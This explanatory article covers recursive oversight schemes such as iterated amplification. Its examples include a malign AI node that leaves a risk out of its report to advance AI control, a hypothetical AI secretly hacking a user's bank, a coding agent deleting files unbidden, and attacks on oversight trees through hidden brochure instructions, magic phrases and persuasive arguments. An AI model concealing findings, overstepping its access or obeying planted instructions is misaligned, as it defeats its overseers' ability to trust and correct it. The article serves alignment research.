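# The cost of caution in recursive oversight: how guarding against malign failures affects honest errors and capability

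## What are benign and malign failures in a tree of overseers?

Recursive oversight is a family of proposals for training AI systems on tasks that no single person can judge. Most training needs some signal of how well the system did. The rules supply that signal in Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. But nobody can tell how good a plan for a city's new rail network is just by reading it, and waiting ten years to find out provides almost no feedback for training. Under recursive oversight, many copies of a person or of a weaker AI system each work on part of the task, and their combined answer is used to train or check a stronger system. The overseer is the person or combination of copies that does the judging.

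The best-known version is iterated amplification. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, developed it in a series of essays, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) formalized it and tested it for the first time. Researchers have since argued at length about how the scheme might fail and whether precautions against its worst failures make ordinary mistakes more common.

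### One question, three subquestions

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person, H, gets the question and access to several copies of the current AI model, X. H asks one copy to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their total cost, and another to look for risks. H then weighs the answers, which takes value judgments as well as arithmetic because H must decide how much delay is worth how much money.

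Amplification means calling one weaker agent many times, each time on a piece of the task. This is slower than asking the agent once, but it gives a better answer if splitting the task helps at all, and a small improvement is enough to learn from.

The next step is distillation, in which X trains on pairs of questions and final answers until it gives, in one pass, roughly the answers that H and the copies needed many calls to reach. A further model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so that H does not have to work through every example. Distillation in the wider sense, training one model to imitate another's output, is common. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, it costs much less than the original training.

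The cycle then repeats, with the improved X acting as H's helpers. H can now get useful answers to harder subquestions, and X trains on the results. At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no help and X learns only what H could have answered alone. X next learns questions that H can answer by splitting them once into subquestions X has already learned to answer, then questions that need more rounds of splitting.

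The process can be unrolled into a tree in which each node is a copy answering one question. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and each of those splits again. With three subquestions at every node and ten levels of splitting, the amplification tree has 88,573 nodes. Nobody has to run the whole tree, because each round of training adds only one level and the distilled model stands in for everything below.

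The ideal limit of amplification is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as the fixed point of amplification, where training a model to imitate a human assisted by that model no longer changes the model. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. HCH still matters in practice because even perfect training would copy its flaws.

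The 2018 trial used only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and a hard-coded algorithm played the part of H. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, at about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm that did the splitting, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The method therefore worked on these problems, but as Christiano and colleagues point out, the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions. H could return a question mark in place of an answer when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, which will matter later.

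### Two ways to give a wrong answer

In February 2018 Christiano described two kinds of failure in machine learning systems. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it cannot handle something new. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended.

Both kinds of failure can happen in the transit tree. Suppose one of the designs includes a cable car, and the copy that estimates construction costs has seen almost no examples of cable cars. It extrapolates from bus lanes and estimates a third of the true cost, so H recommends the wrong design. This is a fairly ordinary benign failure. Nothing in the tree was working towards that result, the next such mistake may well favour the other design, and another node with a better comparison might expose the error.

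Now suppose training has left X with an unintended aim, such as putting more of the world's machinery under AI control. The copy that looks for risks finds a serious fault in the design with more automated signalling. It leaves the fault out and writes a tidy paragraph about minor hazards in both designs, so H again recommends the wrong one. This answer may well look better than an honest one. The skill X used to produce it is the same one that makes X useful, and X will use it to push in the same direction whenever the subject comes up.

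The difference is sharper in a tree, because each node's answer is also an input to the node above. A wrong cost figure can mislead that node but can't make it malign. A malign node can include a twisted argument or a threat in its answer that makes the reader stop cooperating too. An input with that effect is an attack, whether someone designed it or it arose by chance. It could arise by chance through memetic selection, in which ideas win out because they spread well. Hubinger wants all of HCH's optimization power, meaning the selection of the highest-scoring answers from the possible ones, to come from the people in it, and he gives memetic selection as an example of a source to keep out.

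Even if each of the 88,573 nodes had only one chance in 100,000 of turning malign, and the nodes were independent, the chance that at least one turned would be about 59 percent. Copies of one model are not independent, so the real figure could be lower, but they also share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one probably works on the rest. Distillation adds a second route for malign failure, because a corrupted answer at the top becomes training data for the next X.

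Christiano therefore gives priority to malign failures. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He thinks malign failures are less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case, and that they threaten humanity's survival even without other dangerous technology. He likewise defines an aligned system by what it is trying to do. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the person wanted.

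### Where the line blurs

One of his two qualifications is that a benign failure can be as deadly as a malign one if enough depends on the answer, just as human incompetence can be. If the city had asked whether a dam would hold, the botched estimate might have led to people drowning.

The other, more serious one concerns search. Suppose a node predicts what the city's residents want, then searches every possible timetable for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The prediction is nearly right but leaves out people who travel at night. If the node only had to choose between two timetables drawn up by human planners, the omission would hardly matter, since both would include some night service. But when it searches all the timetables the budget allows, the winner will have no night service, because every night bus uses money and adds nothing to the score. With enough optimization power,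 a small error about preferences behaves like a malign failure, because the system works competently against some of the residents even though nobody intended this and no node has a hidden aim.

Attacks by outsiders are also hard to classify. Suppose a contractor hides an instruction in a brochure, the node that reads it obeys, and the contractor's design wins. Christiano counts this as benign. He compares it to a weakness in physical or computer security, which gives people a new way to fight one another without systematically disfavouring human values. "Honest error", the everyday name for a benign failure, is therefore slightly narrower than the term, since most people would not call the hijacked node's answer honest. To H, the case looks much like the malign one. An attack can produce either kind of failure, depending on whose goal the node ends up serving, and a precaution that keeps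 attacks out guards against both.

"Benign" is also used in other ways. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to their owners, also classifies hijacked agents under unintentional harm. There, "benign" means that the person operating the agent meant no harm, regardless of what the agent was pursuing.

Benign and malign failures are hard to tell apart from the outside, even in today's systems. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files without being told to. The agent may have been pursuing a different objective, or it may have misread or forgotten the request. When in doubt, the study's classifier labels an incident a mundane error. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it means the study's count doesn't show how many of the mundane-looking cases were something else. As models get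 better at following instructions, honest error will become a somewhat less plausible explanation.

There is one measurement that comes close to the distinction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to models many times over and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to give the same wrong answer each time, and variance is how much its answers scatter across attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when every mistake is inconsistent. Most of the tests used at least 30 samples per question. They covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety, on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

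Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Even on a single question, attempts longer than the median were much more scattered than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

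This is limited reassurance about malign failures, because bias is not the same as malignity. A node that always prices cable cars like bus lanes makes a consistent error without any bad aim, while an unintended goal that surfaces in one run out of fifty would show up mostly as variance. The researchers also believe the training objectives for their tasks were sound, and they expect consistent error to dominate when the objective is poor, which is the case that makes people worry about malign failure in the first place. The models date from 2025. Averaging several attempts at a question cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged, so in a tree, voting among copies should reduce scattered mistakes but not shared ones.

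### Corrigibility, competitiveness and three precautions

Christiano hoped to sharpen the distinction by changing what each node aims at. A system is corrigible if it is disposed to help its overseer stay informed, stay in control and correct mistakes, including mistakes in the system itself. Hubinger more briefly defines a corrigible system as one that tolerates corrections and safeguards or even assists in them. In the timetable example, a corrigible node would still be wrong about the residents' preferences, but instead of searching for the plan that best fits its guess, it would report the guess, point out that night travel is missing from the data, and leave H able to overrule it.

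Corrigibility also has to be preserved when a question is split. If H divides "What should the city build?" into "What do the residents value?" and "Which plan scores best on those values?", every copy may be perfectly obedient and the tree as a whole will still optimize for an approximate guess at what the residents value. Christiano called his hope of a sharper line "highly speculative". In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves guarantees for a far smaller problem, the off-switch game, which is a mathematical model of whether an agent lets a human turn it off. These guarantees do not yet extend to a tree of nodes answering open-ended questions in ordinary language.

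A safe tree is of little use if nobody would choose to run it. Hubinger notes that doing nothing is also quite safe, but unacceptable. Competitiveness is how close a safer method comes to the unsafe alternative, and he divides it in two. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. The doubled computation in the 2018 trial counts against training competitiveness, but it would be tolerable if it stayed at double at scale. Whether HCH is performance competitive is less certain, because some problems may need a flash of insight that no tree of people passing subquestions to one another can reproduce.

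Caution affects both benign and malign failures, and three measures come up often. A low-bandwidth overseer restricts each node to a small set of inputs that people can check in advance, which is meant to keep attacks out. A limit on optimization power stops nodes from searching so hard that pursuing a slightly wrong target becomes adversarial. Abstention, a more developed version of the question mark in the toy experiments, has a node decline an unfamiliar question, pass it on or ask for help.

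Each measure removes part of the node's input, part of its search, or some of the questions it would otherwise have answered. The copy that priced the cable car already had too little information, and showing it less would not have improved its estimate. If a measure lowers the rate of malign failures, does it raise the rate of benign ones, and how much does it reduce the tree's ability?

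## How does a tree trade capability for reliability?

The three precautions all restrict what a single node does. Reliability amplification, which Christiano described in October 2016, instead puts the same question to several copies of a node and takes the majority answer. Splitting a question makes a tree more capable but adds nodes that can fail, while voting reduces failures at the expense of capability. Whether a tree can become both more capable and more reliable depends on the rate at which it trades one for the other.

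### Splitting adds failures and voting removes them

Suppose one node in a hundred fails at random, and a combined answer is sound only if all ten nodes behind it are sound. The combined answer is then sound with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 percent, and bad about 9.6 percent of the time. This rule is too strict for benign failures, because one wrong cost estimate may not change H's choice. It fits malign failures better, because they can spread up the tree.

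Repeating the process makes this much worse. If X learns to imitate the combined answers, including the bad ones, it starts the next round with a failure rate of 9.6 percent. A second ten-way split raises the rate to 63 percent, and a third raises it to nearly 100 percent. Reinforcement learning, in which X learns from the overseer's score for each answer, tolerates failures better. An overseer that fails one time in a hundred shifts the average score by only about 0.01, so X still has a strong incentive to avoid terrible answers.

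Now put three copies at each node and take a majority vote. If p is the chance that one copy fails, and the copies fail independently, the vote fails when two or three of them do:

failure rate after voting = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 1 percent this comes to about 0.03 percent, roughly 34 times lower. In the tree of 88,573 nodes, where each node had a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning malign, voting at every node would cut the chance of at least one malign result from 59 percent to about 1 in 38,000.

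Voting reduces failures more when it happens at each node, before the failures accumulate. If the tree votes at each of the ten nodes and then combines the results, the answer is bad about 0.3 percent of the time, which is lower than the rate for a single node. If it builds three complete ten-node trees and votes only on their final answers, the rate falls from 9.6 percent to 2.6 percent, which is still higher than for a single node. Even voting at every node helps only if the copies are fairly reliable to begin with. By the same formula, a vote followed by a ten-way split raises the failure rate if it starts above about 3.5 percent.

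### When voting pays

Let one split add Δ′ of capability and multiply the failure rate by R′. Let one vote cost Δ of capability and divide the failure rate by R. Christiano's condition for improving on both counts is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The left side is the capability that splitting gains per unit of reliability it loses, and the right side is the capability that voting loses per unit of reliability it gains. The logarithms are there because failure rates multiply, so two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one.

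In the example above, R′ is about 10 and R is about 34. Their base-10 logarithms are 1 and about 1.5, so voting is worthwhile if each vote loses less than about 1.5 times the capability that one split adds. For example, three splits multiply the failure rate by 1,000, and two votes divide it by 34 × 34, or 1,156, so the tree ends up slightly more reliable than it began. It is also more capable if the two votes lose less capability than the three splits add.

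The figure of 34 depends on the starting rate. Three copies cut a 10 percent failure rate less than fourfold and a 0.1 percent rate more than 300-fold. Christiano therefore thought the plan was almost guaranteed to work if failures start out rare enough and each vote roughly squares the failure rate. But he called squaring the best case and thought voting among real copies would more likely cut the rate by some constant factor. If that factor were only two, the tree would need more than three votes for every ten-way split, so each vote could lose no more than about 0.3 of the capability that a split gains. Voting also cannot make the system more reliable than the human or the training procedure behind it.

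He judged the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". The condition is hard to check because Δ and Δ′ have no agreed unit and both depend on the task.

### What the vote takes for granted

Engineers have long used three computers and a majority vote to catch faults. This works because the calculation has one right answer, which every working computer finds. Christiano's scheme has to handle open questions, so three copies first talk for a while, and then each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves or rejects each proposal, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

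If all three copies are sound, so is the answer. If two are bad, the answer probably is too, but at a 1 percent failure rate this happens only about three times in 10,000. Voting matters most when a single copy is bad, which happens about 3 percent of the time. If the two sound copies can't tell a bad proposal from a good one, the bad one wins a third of the time and the overall failure rate is still 1 percent, so voting doesn't help. The 34-fold figure holds only if the sound copies always spot the bad proposal. If it still wins one time in ten, the failure rate falls only to about 0.3 percent, and voting is worthwhile only if it uses less than about half a split.

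Sound copies also have to be able to agree. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. Unless the copies can recognise other good answers as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate can't go below 1 percent. In the transit example, one copy might propose trams, another bus lanes and a third a longer metro line, each for good reasons.

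This gets harder when the task takes many steps. Suppose the copies choose the tram proposal and its author then goes wrong. The other two can't take over, because the author never shared the plan behind the proposal. The copies would need to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. Christiano noted that it would also be enough if any two could share a plan, as long as the third could arbitrate when one of them failed.

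Another assumption is that the copies are about equally able. With three copies instead of one, the chance that at least one is bad rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. A bad copy no smarter than the others can do limited damage, because they can make up for its influence by choosing carefully. A much smarter one can steer the others towards whichever of their two proposals has a flaw they won't notice, and the vote may then do more harm than good.

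Arguing also takes time. A copy that has a day for a question and spends half of it criticising the other proposals has half a day left to think about its own. This lost time is much of what Δ measures, and Christiano did not know whether anything could make up for it.

Finally, whatever counts the votes can also fail. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains how the mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem for circuits built from unreliable parts. His majority gate takes three inputs and outputs whichever value appears at least twice, but with probability ε it gives the wrong output. If ε is one sixth or more, the vote cannot improve on its inputs. If ε is smaller, the vote can improve on them, but its failure rate cannot fall below ε. With ε at 0.1 percent, three copies that each fail 1 percent of the time give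 a combined failure rate of about 0.13 percent, an eightfold gain compared with 34-fold for a perfect gate. Votes with more inputs tolerate a noisier gate, but their failure rate still cannot fall below ε. In an amplification tree, the gate is whatever combines the approvals, and if that is another copy of X, it is as fallible as the copies it is checking.

### A million steps without an error

Splitting and voting can be very effective when the task suits them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six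 disks and fail completely with more.

MAKER made a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model, for every move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next call. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away any response that was longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or in the wrong format.

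If each response is wrong with probability p, the system needs a lead of k votes, and the task has s steps, then the chance of finishing without any error is at least

(1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)⁻ˢ

provided that p is below one half and errors are independent. With short responses, p was around 1 in 1,000. A system without voting would then make about a thousand mistakes along the way. A lead of two votes gives a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at the same error rate a lead of four would be enough for a billion.

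The run was perfect, but it required at least three responses for every move, or more than 3.1 million calls to the model. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds. Choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models that Meyerson and colleagues considered. More advanced reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake, because even a million calls to them would be expensive.

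Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could rule out heavy overlap but not slight overlap. The full run of a million steps did show some overlap. If errors were independent, the first two responses should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps, but this happened considerably more often when the system accepted long or badly formatted responses. Discarding those responses reduced the number of shared errors. A discarded response can be replaced with one more call, but when a node refuses a question outright, the node above it lacks an answer, and such refusals accumulate across a tree.

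One step needed 18 votes because some copies misread which end of a list was the top of the peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. In the sample responses, two copies that made this mistake chose the same wrong move but wrote down different resulting positions. The system compared whole answers, so it counted these as two different answers, and the votes for the wrong move were split. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples. But it was partly luck that the same misreading didn't always produce the same answer.

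MAKER met nearly all of Christiano's assumptions because of how Meyerson and colleagues chose and set up the task. Each step had a single right answer that the system could match exactly. The researchers supplied the strategy and the way to split the task, and no copy had to persuade another of anything. Reliability required extra calls but no loss of ability, because every step was already easy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from the insight needed to find one, and they tested only execution. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle.

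A smaller experiment came closer to an amplification tree. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini decided how to split multiplication problems into parts, voting on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit by five-digit problem right and reached 95 percent on six-digit ones. Multiplication has only one right answer, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether copies could agree on a transit plan.

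### Copies tend to make the same mistakes

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic problem in a comment on Christiano's essay. The scheme seems to assume that a copy has only a small chance of failing on any given question. When most copies get a question wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If four copies in five price a cable car as if it were a bus lane, a single copy is wrong 80 percent of the time, but a majority of three is wrong about 90 percent of the time.

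Shah's own answer was that reliability amplification is meant to reduce the chance that a copy stops being corrigible, not to correct this kind of mistake. He thought that chance depended more on the copy's motives than on the question. On this reading, voting can reduce malign failures while increasing benign ones. The other copies usually outvote one that turns against the task at random one time in a hundred, but a mistaken belief that most copies share usually wins the vote. Shah then asked why there wouldn't also be inputs that make almost every copy incorrigible. Voting can't help against those, and the proposed defence is to limit what each node sees.

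Experiments have since shown the benign half of this. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, at least 64 times. Compared with a single attempt, taking the majority answer lowered the chance of being right on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because accuracy improved greatly on a few questions. An overseer who watched only the average would have thought voting was harmless. Bahuguna also tried using agreement among the first eight answers to decide when to take more votes. This saved some computation but was no more accurate than voting every time.

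Agreement among copies is a weak sign that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer-science class had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question. On GPQA Diamond, when at least 80 percent of the largest model's attempts agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but about as accurate. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record model versions, but when Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions, the larger model was again more consistent without being more accurate.

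These models are old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 77 percent of the time with reasoning on and 65 percent with it off. On the AIME mathematics competition, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the figures were 26 and 14 percent, so wrong votes scatter more when more wrong answers are possible.

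Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37 percent to 14 percent, which roughly cancelled the effect of the greater agreement among errors. On the main set of mathematics problems, going from one attempt to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, so the greater agreement does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Hägele and colleagues, who compared longer attempts with shorter ones, that longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers.

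*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a vote:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors of two attempts have an average correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. Trying to lower the correlation by giving the copies different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, did not help in this competition. Changes to the prompts moved the score by about two points in either direction, while a stronger model scored eight points higher.

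Using different models doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The six points lost by voting are the kind of loss of capability Christiano had in mind, and the vote didn't improve accuracy in return. Ding's smaller comparison also found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

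Even a few shared failures greatly reduce the gain from voting in the worked example. Suppose that one failure in ten hits all three copies at once and the rest are independent. Voting then cuts a 1 percent failure rate to about 0.12 percent, an eightfold gain, and is worthwhile only if it uses up no more than about 0.9 of a split. If a third of failures are shared, the gain is less than threefold, and the limit falls to half a split. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme case for a set of different safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion when their failures are independent, and in 10 percent of cases when their failures always coincide.

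These experiments all measured ordinary mistakes on test questions, and malign failures could be more or less correlated than those. Christiano modelled a fallible agent as a mixture, in which each call has a small chance of reaching a bad agent instead of a good one. This model fits a copy that goes wrong in one run out of a hundred because of chance in its reasoning, and voting would probably catch most such cases. But copies of X all run on the same trained network. If training gave X a lasting unintended aim, every copy has that aim, and three copies would vote for the same omission from the risk report.

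## What is lost when each node sees only a small piece of the problem?

Voting does not protect against an input that makes every copy fail. Christiano's example was that if a clever enough argument could persuade him to sabotage the group's work, ten copies of him shown that argument would all sabotage it.

He used the term "security amplification" for defending against such inputs by combining many corrigible copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He proposed that no copy should ever read enough of an input for it to work as an attack, which makes the tree a low-bandwidth overseer. The drawback is that this limit also keeps nodes from reading useful arguments.

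### Working on a text that nobody reads

Christiano's method, meta-execution, uses messages, which are short texts that can contain pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [red], that stands for another message or another copy. A node sees the label but not what it stands for.

Suppose the city's question comes with a contractor's brochure for a tram. The first node sees only something like "What should the city do about the design in [red], given the wishes in [blue]?", where [red] is a pointer to the brochure. The node can open a pointer, create a new copy, message a copy and see the reply, or finish by writing its own reply. It might ask a new copy whether [red] gives a construction cost. That copy opens [red], finds only "a document whose paragraphs are [green]", and asks other copies about the paragraphs. They ask about sentences, and eventually one copy sees a single figure. Replies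 can also contain pointers, so a finding can pass up the tree without every node opening it.

The last step, turning the final message into text, works the same way. The system asks for the first character of the answer, then for the rest, and it can break even those requests into yes-or-no questions. A budget keeps the process finite. The first copy might start with a billion operations. It uses one whenever it looks at or sends a message, and it gives part of the remainder to any copy it consults. A copy that runs out must reply at once, though it may reply that it needed more.

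The simplest of several attacks Christiano imagined against the scheme was a magic phrase, a few words that make any copy fail when it reads them. If the contractor prints the phrase in the brochure, no copy has to see it whole, because different copies handle the separate words and others see only the structure of the sentence. To succeed, the contractor would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves while consulting one another, and the copies can make that harder by varying their wording at random. Reading everything word by word would be very slow, so Christiano spread the work over repeated rounds of amplification and distillation, some splitting documents into sentences and others splitting sentences into words.

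Persuasive arguments are harder to guard against, because some part of the tree has to decide whether the argument is sound. Copies could check its steps in the abstract, by asking whether [conclusion] follows from [first premise] and [second premise]. But Christiano could imagine an argument that convinces a node, still convinces it when it reviews an outline of how it was convinced, and survives every further level of review. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure such an argument should count as an attack.

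He later added a note that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Security amplification also removes only the weaknesses that a model inherits from the human. Training can introduce new weaknesses, which need a separate remedy.

### How small is small enough?

Small pieces are a defence only if they are too simple to contain an attack. Christiano measured the complexity of a question by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it:

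k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person making up questions at random produces Q. Half the time, this person first invents a larger question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it.

Under this rule, a subquestion counts as simple if it comes up in many different places. "When did this happen?" is part of working out what caused a war, a bankruptcy or a train crash, so it is more likely than any of those questions in full. If each question has N subquestions, then

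µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where Q′ is the subquestion and the sum covers every question Qᵢ that leads to it. The 2 is there because the person uses this method only half of the time. The subquestion is therefore simpler than the original question as long as the original accounts for no more than 1/2N of the sum. With 16 subquestions, the limit is one part in 32. Someone who sees only the subquestion must have no better than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original, so each split has to discard about five bits of information about it.

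The hope is that even the simplest attack is more complex than the basic questions that can be answered without splitting. The tree would then break any input complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. Christiano was sure this was not yet the right definition of complexity. Still, the condition shows how this protection can cause honest errors. A piece becomes safer by revealing less about the whole, and a node that isn't told what its answer is for may not detect that it got the wrong question.

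Christiano also guessed at how many questions are safe. He imagined a thoughtful AI researcher, briefed on every known kind of attack, and asked how many random questions a search would go through before one of them corrupted the researcher. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and fairly unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between the danger begins. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 50 years to write 10⁸. But he suspected that people who looked for attacks on purpose would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often, which would shorten the search to between five years and three weeks. These are intuitions, since nobody had run the search.

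In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, treated the two numbers as counts of the different inputs a node may ever receive.

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
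| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Messages in typical English can be longer because most strings of words never occur in it. At the lower limit, a node could read "Which of the two designs would cost less to maintain?" but would have no room left for the two figures. Even the upper limit, a size that Christiano considered unsafe, is only a fairly long sentence. Replies from other nodes also count toward the limit.

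### A human replaced by a table

If a node can receive only a fixed set of inputs, a lookup table of the human's responses could replace the human. Saunders drew this conclusion and suggested using it as a test. If no arrangement of lookup tables, however large, can do a task, a low-bandwidth overseer cannot do it either.

A table has some advantages. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 questions a year, filling in 10⁸ entries would take about 500 person-years, which is a lot of work but possible. Saunders pointed out that a community of researchers could spend a long time on the difficult entries in advance and train the human to handle them, so a node's answer might be better than what someone would think of on the spot. He compared this with a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as they can and apply common sense to it. With small inputs, Saunders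 thought, people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn the result instead of learning to reason from people.

People can do many things they can't fully explain. Christiano took up an example from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety. A translator who has learned from many French and English sentences may be able to use that knowledge only when reading a whole sentence. If no copy may look at the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this and proposed to split tasks anyway. The transit tree would lose the judgment of an engineer who can look at a route map and sense that one junction will jam without being able to say why.

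In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that the loss would extend beyond skills like translation. People also rely on knowledge they cannot put into words to work out what a request means and to decide how to help someone without taking control away from them. Natural language is full of ambiguity, and a reader with a shallow grasp of it often misses a sentence's second meaning. An overseer that works in fragments would therefore take requests too literally without knowing it. In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into the user's bank without being detected, not realizing that the user would think this wrong.

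Christiano replied that this was a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought a competent system could probably avoid the mistake, and that such mistakes would not stop the user from correcting the system afterwards. On this view, most of Wei Dai's objection becomes a prediction that there will be more benign failures, and Christiano granted much of it. He expected that a small core of basic questions could not reliably detect ambiguities, and accepted that misunderstandings, some dangerous, might become more common. He was aiming for an AI that could discuss this risk with people and act sensibly within its limits.

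That aim depends on the system recognising its limits, a skill that small inputs could damage. Wei Dai asked how an overseer that improvises a way of judging people's values could know where its method stops working. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors might be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a simple systematic error such as overconfidence. In the same discussion, Saunders suggested that versions of the tree with more information might be competent but work against the user, while tightly restricted versions might avoid this but be incompetent. He didn't know whether any version in between would be good enough on both counts.

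### Getting the lost skill from elsewhere

Christiano hoped that the tree could learn to use outside sources for skills it no longer had. It could consult dictionaries, databases and human experts, learn which to trust, and store the results in a form the model could use later. The transit tree might not be able to judge a junction, but it could ask an engineer who can, and compare the engineer's past forecasts with what happened.

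A corrupt expert or a planted document can still mislead the tree, so Christiano saw a trade-off between the benefits and risks of outside facts. He wrote of the security problem that "we haven't eliminated the problem, but we've potentially isolated it". The nodes would stay safe, and the danger would come from how the tree uses what it looks up.

Wei Dai doubted that this would help. If the nodes do little more than carry out literal instructions, it isn't clear why anyone should use the tree to learn from outside sources instead of training a model on them directly. The original dilemma also applies to the outside expert. Learning from the expert in large pieces risks corrupting the expert and then learning corrupted judgments, while learning in small pieces misses the knowledge that the expert cannot put into words.

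He also asked why the scheme would need people at all, since people who handle tiny inputs by fixed rules are working like transistors. Christiano gave two reasons and considered the first more important. First, someone might be able to write down a sound procedure that is far too slow to run, and amplification could turn it into something competitive. Second, people reading short inputs can express much more than hand-written code can. Christiano thought that if amplification works at all, there is about an even chance that it will rest on an explicit set of basic questions that people understand, rather than a messier set learned from people.

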